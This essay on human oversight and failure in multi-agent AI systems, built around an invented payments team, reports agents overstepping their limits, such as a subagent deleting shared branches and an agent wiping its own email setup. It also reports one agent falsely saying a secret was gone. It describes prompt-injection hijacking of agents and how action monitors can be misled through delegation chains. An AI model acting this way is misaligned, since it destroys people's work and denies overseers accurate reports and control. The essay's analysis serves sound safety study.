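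The information an agent receives also affects what it does. Anthropic scans files and web pages before its agent reads them, and adds a warning to any that seem to contain an attempt to hijack the agent. The warning only influences the agent, because the agent still reads the suspicious text.

Withholding information can be more effective. Anthropic uses a separate model to judge the agent's actions and hides the agent's explanations from it, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The model also doesn't see the results of the agent's searches, so if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the model can't check whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

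In the invented team, the testing agent needs more information. If the team gave it a list of every function that uses the changed code, it could write a test for the amounts charged.

### How authority gets lost in a chain of agents

Large jobs may pass through several agents. Suppose the engineer in the invented team asks a coordinating agent to "tidy up after the yen repair". The agent decides that old branches, separate lines of work on the same code, are in the way. It starts a subagent, a second agent that works for the first, and tells it to delete every branch older than 30 days from the shared server. The subagent then deletes them, although no person gave that order.

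A subagent may be unable to tell whether the user authorised its task. Language models distinguish the user's messages from other text by their label, and when one agent starts another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic explains that the task therefore also looks fully authorised to the model that monitors the subagent. A soldier can check an order against rules of engagement that the person giving it may not have written, but the subagent has only the order.

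Anthropic therefore checks work when one agent delegates it to another and again when the results come back. At delegation, the checking model can still compare the instruction with the user's own words and block it. It should do so in the invented case, because "tidy up" does not clearly authorise anyone to delete shared work. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

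The check on return is meant to catch a subagent that was given a harmless task but followed hidden instructions in a web page it read. The checking model reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the top of the results and still passes them to the agent that delegated the work.

A check at delegation can recover what the user wrote but not necessarily what the user meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions its system had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the checking model had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. The check on return can stop a bad result from spreading if the first agent acts on the warning, but it cannot restore deleted branches or recall a file the subagent has already sent to a stranger.

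Longer chains of agents could be riskier. If each check compares an instruction only with the conversation one level up, a third agent's task will look authorised if it matches the coordinating agent's order. The hypothetical team could reduce this risk by attaching the engineer's original words to every delegation and never giving a subagent wider permissions than the agent that started it. It is hard to say how much the two checks help in practice, because Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for them.

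### How an agent influences its supervisor

Agents also influence the people who supervise them, by shaping what those people notice and which options they consider. In the invented team, the engineer reads the coding agent's summary before she reads its code. The summary may describe the yen repair as "a correction to receipts", which is accurate but draws her attention away from the charging code. If the agent offers her two repairs and recommends one, she still makes the final decision, but she may never think of a third.

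Repeated contact with an AI system can also change how people judge cases on their own. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports tests of this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

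Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. The model classified 65 per cent of new groups as "more sad", amplifying the small bias in the answers. This happened partly because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the model on correct labels with a 3-point bias, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as "more sad". The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the model could be right most often by always giving the more common answer.

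Next, a new set of 50 people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. In each of 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's and could then change their own. Their initial answers became steadily more biased, from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before they saw the model's, so they could not have been copying.

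The same procedure with people in place of the model produced no significant increase in bias. Participants changed their answers in 33 per cent of disagreements with the model, but in only 11 per cent of those with another person. The researchers switched the labels to test whether the difference came from the answers themselves or from the belief that an AI system had given them. People who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time in the last block, as did people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI system. Both the answers and the label therefore contributed.

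In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors. With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were about equal in relative size, yet participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

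A third experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing a series of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each. The share who chose a white man rose from 32 to 38 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28 to 27 per cent.

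Glickman and Sharot repeated parts of this work with new participants. When 50 people worked only with the biased dot algorithm, their bias reached 5.0 points and grew with practice. Another 50 worked only with the accurate algorithm and reduced their average error by 3.6 points. Glickman and Sharot also replicated the Stable Diffusion result in a slightly different task. They did not establish how long any of these effects last.

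The face experiment also did not test a full feedback loop. Bias passed from people to a model and then to other people, but nobody retrained the model on the last group's answers. The participants were paid volunteers making quick judgements, not engineers reviewing an agent's work. It is therefore uncertain how strongly the effect applies to the invented team.

If it does apply, the engineer cannot protect herself just by forming her own opinion before she reads the agent's summary. Participants in the face experiment did much the same in every trial, and their judgement still shifted. She would also need to compare her reviews with something that doesn't come from the agent, such as the bank's record of what customers paid.

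## When is human control enough to make someone responsible?

The shops that lost money through the invented team's yen repair will want to know who is responsible. They may well blame the engineer, because she approved the change. But she wrote neither the code nor the tests, and nothing she saw suggested that the charging code was involved. Blaming her might be unfair, but if nobody is to blame, the shops have no one to hold accountable for their losses.

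Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm for which no person is morally responsible. The term goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. Such a machine may behave in ways that its programmer could not foresee and its user could not influence, so neither seems to have had the control that blame requires.

The law can partly get around this gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court might therefore order the invented company to repay the shops even if nobody there deserved moral blame.

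### When the nearest person takes the blame

People may also blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names such a person after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in 1979 and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. But they had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

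The pilots of Air France Flight 447 raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it, but the aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This leaves only the pilot to blame when the failure lies in the interaction between pilot and autopilot.

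Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their coverage, mostly in American media, so it is hard to say how common moral crumple zones are.

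### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the kind of control someone must have to be fairly held responsible. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Severe agoraphobia can stop a process from responding to reasons, as when someone sees the reason to go outside and rescue another person but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

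The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To test this, they ask what the system would do if things were different, an approach they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They describe an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The release tool in the invented team has a similar defect, because it would have let the yen repair through whether or not the amounts were right.

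The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody means any harm, and somebody knows each relevant fact, but there is a responsibility gap because no one person understands both things.

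The condition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand", so ignorance is not always an excuse. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Users likewise have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult. The undercharging probably traces to the engineer in the invented team if she could have found every use of the changed function with a one-minute search, but probably not if the only person who knew about the old workaround left years ago. Many real cases will fall between these two, and the condition doesn't specify how hard someone has to look.

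### Why a stop button is not enough

A person with a stop button can interrupt a system without meeting either condition. If someone presses the button by reflex whenever a light comes on, the system responds to whatever triggers the light, which may have nothing to do with the relevant reasons. The manager on call in the invented team has a button but no light, so the wrong charges continue just as correct ones would. Tracing also fails if the person with the button doesn't understand the system or doesn't realise they are answerable for it.

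A decision made in an instant can still be meaningful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and instinctively slams the stop button. They count this as a real decision because the person recognised the danger and acted on it. They call the button a "pseudo-option" if it is broken, or if it works but the company ignores what its overseers do.

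People also seem to notice when they lack a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight, involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are.

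A person can sometimes have meaningful control without being present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander could control an autonomous weapon through careful planning, with no operator at the moment of attack. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the software.

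### Turning the conditions into a design

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that designers can work on. The invented team might apply them as follows:

1. **An explicit moral domain.** The team states where the agents can work and where they ought to, and software keeps them there. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
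2. **Compatible representations.** The engineer and the agents have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. At present she thinks "all tests passed" covers charges, while the testing agent has tested only receipts.
3. **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody is responsible for more than they have authority over, or has authority over more than they are able to control. If the manager must answer for wrong charges, she needs to see them and have time to act.
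4. **Explicit links between the agents' actions and people's decisions.** Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences knows at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, the team can trace any wrong charge back to the decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these four properties through discussions across several disciplines. They illustrate the properties with automated cars and hiring software but do not test them. They consider each property necessary but do not claim that the four together are sufficient.

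According to Sterz and colleagues, a person overseeing an AI system needs four things to reduce risks effectively: the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on fails this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly recommends that overseers have stimulating work and some autonomy. An overseer can have the wrong intentions without malice. For example, someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand to avoid justifying the override.

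Both lists require more than formal authority. Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and self-control largely match the requirement that ability and authority fit responsibility, and their knowledge condition matches the need for compatible representations. A hiring manager who signs whatever the software recommends does not meet all the conditions on either list. The stated domain and the record of decisions have no direct counterpart in Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because they are features of the system rather than the overseer.

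Both groups also separate responsibility from good conduct. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control make an overseer morally responsible, but that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. A racist who overrides a university's admissions software to reject applicants of colour is fully responsible for doing so, but his oversight is not effective.

### The crash in Delray Beach

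Early on 1 March 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model 3 to work in Delray Beach, Florida, on a road he used every day. He set the cruise control to 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, then turned on automatic steering. Tesla calls this combination of driver assistance features Autopilot. Just under ten seconds later, the car hit the side of a truck that was crossing the road at about 11 mph. The truck's driver had failed to stop at a stop sign. Neither the man nor his car had braked, and the man died.

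The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a collision between a Tesla using Autopilot and a semitrailer truck. According to its report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the car detected no hands on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. At the speed the car was going, Autopilot waited about 25 seconds before its first warning, so a warning could not have come in time. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the car's emergency braking to react to crossing traffic.

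Autopilot failed the tracking condition because it held its lane and speed just as it would have if the truck had not been there. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system with such a weakness can still meet the condition if people keep it out of situations it cannot handle. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways without cross traffic, and the road around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. But the software let drivers use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, although the NTSB found that systems like Autopilot could already recognise the type of road.

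The tracing condition gives a less clear result. The driver had researched Teslas for years, and the manual told him to keep his hands on the wheel. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. He could therefore have understood the risk, although the NTSB also noted that people are poor at monitoring automation and that he probably relied on it too much.

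Tesla had more knowledge and more power. After a similar fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla never officially responded. It later told the NTSB that these limits do not apply to driver assistance, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla's position resembles that of the programmers who leave all responsibility for a weapon to its commanders. But disclaiming responsibility could hardly keep people at Tesla from meeting the tracing condition, since after Williston they were in a position to understand the danger and to realize that others might blame them. However, the NTSB refers only to the company in its report, and tracing requires an individual.

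The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could have dealt with every carmaker at once. The NTSB had asked it to find a way to verify that carmakers enforce the limits. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it identified a defect.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention. It lists Tesla's design and Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use as contributing causes, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verification. The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign blame or legal liability. Tesla's argument would make the car driver a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for every failure outside the intended conditions. The NTSB's finding avoids this without treating him as helpless, since he could have braked.

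### Whose reasons count?

The car in Delray Beach did track one human reason, the driver's wish to go 14 mph over the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that an automated car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, whatever the driver prefers. By that standard, the car was failing the tracking condition before the truck appeared.

The condition doesn't settle such conflicts. It requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, whether they belong to users, designers or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control. They argue that such control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it, and that people can agree on the condition while disagreeing about which values a system should serve. This is a reasonable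 answer to the objection that their account permits evil, since the commander is the person to blame.

It is less helpful to a designer. Suppose the head of sales in the invented team wants every repair released within an hour, while customers would rather wait for a correct charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred because people disagree about morals, and they recommend interviews and workshops with the people affected. The team would learn from these what everyone wants, but someone would still have to decide whether to put speed or accuracy first.

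### Can anyone measure tracking?

Once a team has chosen a reason, it can test whether its system responds to that reason. The invented team could secretly submit 50 changes that alter the amounts charged and 50 that do not. If its checks stop 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, the system tracks the reason fairly well. If they stop 10 of each, the system doesn't track the reason at all, even though the checks caught 10 bad changes. But the test covers only reasons that somebody thought to include, and the yen repair went wrong because nobody had thought about charges.

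There is also no agreed minimum level of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for a reasonable threshold that depends on the purpose, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave open how much meaningful control is enough. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the concept of meaningful control as subjective and ambiguous. Sterz and colleagues defend their own conditions as intentionally vague, because someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing admissions software may need only the power to disregard its advice.

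That defence works well for design, where a team can improve a system without knowing exactly how good it must be. It works less well after an accident, when people want to know whether a particular person had enough control to deserve the blame.

### When many people share control

Large organisations spread decisions over so many people that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the path from a political decision to go to war to a single attack into 24 stages. People who decide early have time to think but know little about the eventual situation, while those who decide late know more but may have only seconds. The paper concludes that meaningful human control emerges from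 many people's interactions with technology over time. A critic could object that if control belongs only to the system as a whole, no particular person is responsible.

Sterz and colleagues reply that responsibility doesn't shrink when people share it. If an overseer and the company that deploys a system both have sufficient power, knowledge and self-control, both are responsible for the risk. This explains why the driver's inattention in Delray Beach does not excuse Tesla. The reply doesn't resolve cases where one person has the power and another has the knowledge, because neither then meets all the conditions for responsibility. For simplicity, Sterz and colleagues' definition also leaves out the responsibility of a group as a whole, though they say others could adapt it.

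Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would treat such a split as a design fault to fix before anything goes wrong. Besides helping to find a culprit, tracing in their account requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm. The invented team could appoint someone to answer for the amounts charged, give her the bank's record every hour and let her freeze releases. Giving her only the title would create another moral crumple zone.

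## Why does the whole behave in ways that no part was designed to produce?

The undercharging in the invented team came from a correct repair and an old workaround, and either would have been harmless without the other.

### What emergence means

A traffic jam is emergent in the broad sense that safety engineers use, because it arises from how cars interact and is not a property of any single car. Every car in it moves forward, but the jam often moves backward along the road because cars leave at the front while others join at the back. Emergent behaviour can still be predictable, and traffic engineers predict jams every day.

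In the 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a narrower idea called weak emergence. A state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the starting conditions and the known rules that the parts follow, but only by simulating the system step by step. A common example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Although these rules are simple, there is no general shortcut for working out what an arbitrary starting pattern will do.

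Weak emergence is enough to explain an accident in a payment service. It requires only that people cannot always predict how known parts will behave together without running them. The explanation doesn't need strong emergence, which would mean that the whole has powers nobody could explain from its parts even in principle.

Bedau's definition fits AI agents loosely. The rules a language model follows are hard to find among its billions of numbers, and the same agent may act differently on two runs of the same task. A trial run therefore shows only one way a group of agents might act, and the team has to repeat it to learn how much the results vary.

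*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates cases where interactions between agents make an existing failure more or less common from cases where they create a new one. A coding agent that sometimes misreads instructions will probably do so more often if another agent rewrites the instructions first. But if two agents each wait for the other to finish, the work stops, which is a failure neither could have alone.

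### Safety belongs to the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety is an emergent property. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one of its valves, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve is connected to and when people open it. She distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the chance that a component does what its specification requires.

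The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how a system can fail without any part breaking. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs for landing, sensors in the legs probably gave a brief signal like the one that indicates touchdown. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could give such a signal, but the software's written requirements did not mention it, and the software met those requirements. More reliable sensors and software of the same design would not have prevented the crash.

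Leveson therefore treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on how the parts behave together, and she based a hazard analysis method, STPA, on that idea. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, likewise argues for checks on whole groups of agents as well as on each agent.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after Three Mile Island, where operators had inferred the water level in the reactor from the level in another tank, which misled them. He argued that systems with two properties are most prone to such accidents. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately see or understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack in which to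 stop or substitute something else.

A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a cancelled lecture rarely causes trouble elsewhere the same day. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how its parts interact. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both complexity and coupling, and argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they may be rare but are bound to happen eventually.

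Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They credited training, redundancy and a habit of reporting mistakes. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because Perrow predicted that accidents would eventually happen without saying when, and partly because he offered no way to measure complexity or coupling.

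His two properties are still a useful guide to what a team can change. In the invented team, interactions are complex because receipts and charges share a currency function, and coupling is tight because a release reaches every customer in four minutes. The team could simplify the interactions by giving charges their own function, or loosen the coupling by slowing the release.

### When two controllers give different orders

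On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same height towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each had a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend.

The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his collision warning system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the danger himself less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, whose screen did not show these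 instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

Either source of instructions should have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it:

| Who directs the aircraft | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller alone | Descends | Stays level | They pass |
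| TCAS alone | Climbs | Descends | They pass |
| The controller and TCAS, as happened | Descends | Descends | They collide |

TCAS worked as its designers intended. The controller's instruction came late but was reasonable given what he could see. German investigators criticised the delay and the Tupolev crew's decision to go against TCAS. They also found that the rules for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Aviation authorities have since clarified that pilots should follow TCAS.

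Adding a second safeguard can therefore create a danger that neither safeguard poses alone. Suppose the invented team's software counts restoring an old version as a release. A faulty version has reached 30 per cent of customers when the manager freezes releases, and a second later the release tool tries to restore the old version. The freeze blocks the restoration, so those customers keep the faulty version until somebody works out why it failed. Acting alone, the manager would have stopped the fault from spreading and the tool would have removed it. A rule that a freeze never blocks a restoration would fix this, but to write it, someone has to consider the two safeguards together.

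### When automated actors react to each other

Feedback occurs when the effects of an action influence the next one. Suppose that in the invented service, the shops' checkout software resends delayed payments, and the extra requests delay other payments. If every 100 delays cause another 50, an initial 100 become 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200 in all. If every 100 cause another 90, the total is 1,000. If every 100 cause another 110, each round is larger than the last, and the delays grow until the service fails or someone intervenes.

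If each disturbance causes another *g* times its size, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original, as long as *g* is below 1. Reactions from different software can add together to raise *g*. Suppose three brands of checkout software each contribute 0.3. Then *g* is 0.9, and the service multiplies any disturbance by ten but recovers. A fourth identical brand raises *g* to 1.2, and the service no longer recovers by itself. Each maker could have tested its software alone, found that it multiplied delays by about 1.4, and reasonably called it safe.

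The Flash Crash hit US markets on 6 May 2010. Prices were already falling that afternoon when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.

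Within minutes, the main indices fell another 5 or 6 per cent and then recovered almost as quickly. As other automated traders withdrew, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The selling program followed its instructions, and it would probably have been harmless in a market where high volume meant that many people wanted to buy. The regulators' account is incomplete, because a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing (placing orders he meant to cancel), and US authorities said that he had contributed to the crash.

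A simple rule helped end the fall by automatically pausing trading on the futures exchange for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) discusses such circuit breakers, which can stop a system without any model of how it works, but he considers them much weaker than a limit derived from such a model. For example, engineers can prove that automated cars will never collide if they obey rules such as keeping far enough behind the next car to stop even when it brakes as hard as physically possible. No one can offer a comparable proof for a stock market.

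Manheim proposes a middle way in which software monitors for unusual behaviour and people revise the limits at their own pace rather than approve each decision. The invented team could pause resent payments whenever their number doubled within a minute. Nobody would need to know which checkout software was responsible, but the rule would sometimes pause resent payments during a harmless rush of customers at the start of a sale.

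### How small errors accumulate

An agent that gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time can still fail often on long jobs. If errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of completing a 20-step job is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For 100 steps it is about 37 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of its 20-step jobs, the agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

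If checks catch and repair nine out of ten errors before the next step, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, and the agent completes about 98 per cent of its 20-step jobs.

Many chains of agents lack such checks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain still produced a confident estimate. A person who saw only the final number would have had no sign that anything was missing.

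Assuming that steps fail independently can make a chain look less reliable than it is. If an agent misunderstands 1 per cent of its jobs, gets every step of those jobs wrong and gets everything else right, each step is 99 per cent reliable and 99 per cent of whole jobs succeed, however long the chain. Real agents probably fall between this case and full independence. A team therefore learns more by counting how many whole jobs succeed than by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

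### When checkers miss the same things

Teams often add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. If each checker misses 10 per cent of faulty changes and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But checkers trained on the same examples, or working from the same description, tend to miss the same faults.

Let *p* be the share of faults that each checker misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a fault is the chance under independence, *p*², plus the covariance, which measures how far the misses go together. For two checkers with the same miss rate, the covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so:

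P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 faulty changes, 550 get through instead of 100. The second checker removes less than half of the faults the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths. To bring the combined miss rate back to 1 per cent at that correlation, each checker would have to miss just under 2 per cent of faults by itself.

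The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but a team can measure its own by planting faults. Suppose the invented team plants 1,000 faults, and the testing agent and the engineer each miss 100. If 10 of the faults they miss are the same, their misses are independent. If 55 are the same, the correlation is 0.5. In the yen repair, their misses were probably almost identical, because the agent wrote its tests from the engineer's message and she relied on those tests.

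Letting reviewers talk to each other can make them less independent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a group of agents that criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents told to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint. These two cases don't establish how often discussion among agents makes an answer worse, but they suggest that reviewers should record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

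### What happens when researchers run groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised agents reported to a coordinating agent, decentralised agents debated with one another, and hybrid groups did both. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and overall computing budget the same. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

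On average, several agents did about as well as one, with a difference of −0.3 per cent, but they did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. On financial analysis, centralised groups scored 0.631 and single agents 0.349, an improvement of 81 per cent. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, independent groups scored 0.170 and single agents 0.568, a drop of 70 per cent.

The records of the runs suggest why. Three agents could usefully divide the financial work, with one reading the news, another reading the company's filings and a third assessing its operations. But crafting a wall in Minecraft needed only one agent, which looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A group given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and it used much of its limited budget on messages about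 the task.

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups of agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent groups failed about 63 per cent of the time, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed about 53 per cent of the time. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect on performance. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that a central checker prevents errors from spreading.

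Larger groups may also increase each agent's workload. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in software tasks, each agent processed the least text with about eight agents, and the amount rose as the group grew further. This amount gives little indication of whether the software worked.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven popular frameworks for building groups of AI agents. Human experts sorted the failures in a sample into 14 types, and a language model then labelled all 1,642 records. The systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework.

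A little over 40% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or failed to stop when they should have. About a third came from misalignment between agents, as when one ignored another's input. The rest came from weak verification. In one system, the agents reviewing a chess program checked that the code compiled but not whether it followed the rules of chess.

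A single agent can also produce many of these failures, such as repeating a step, so they are not really emergent. Misalignment between agents is the clearest case of failure through interaction, though a better model might make fewer mistakes there too. Cemri and colleagues improved results by up to 15.6 per cent by redesigning roles and workflows while keeping the same models. This shows that design matters, although most of the failures remained. The models were mostly from the GPT-4 generation, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

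The labels also deserve some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, had several language models judge the same failed runs, and their diagnoses differed. It also found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. The invented team's release tool would miss such a run for the same reason it missed the undercharging.

Laboratory tasks leave out strangers, personal email and other people's agents. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) included all three in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat channels, put few limits on what the agents could run, and invited 20 researchers to try to make them fail over two weeks. The paper describes 11 cases of failure.

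In the first, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It wiped its own email setup instead, after she had approved the idea twice, and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server. The next day, Ash wrote a public post about what had happened at its owner's request. A day later, the researchers learned that an agent outside the laboratory had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password.

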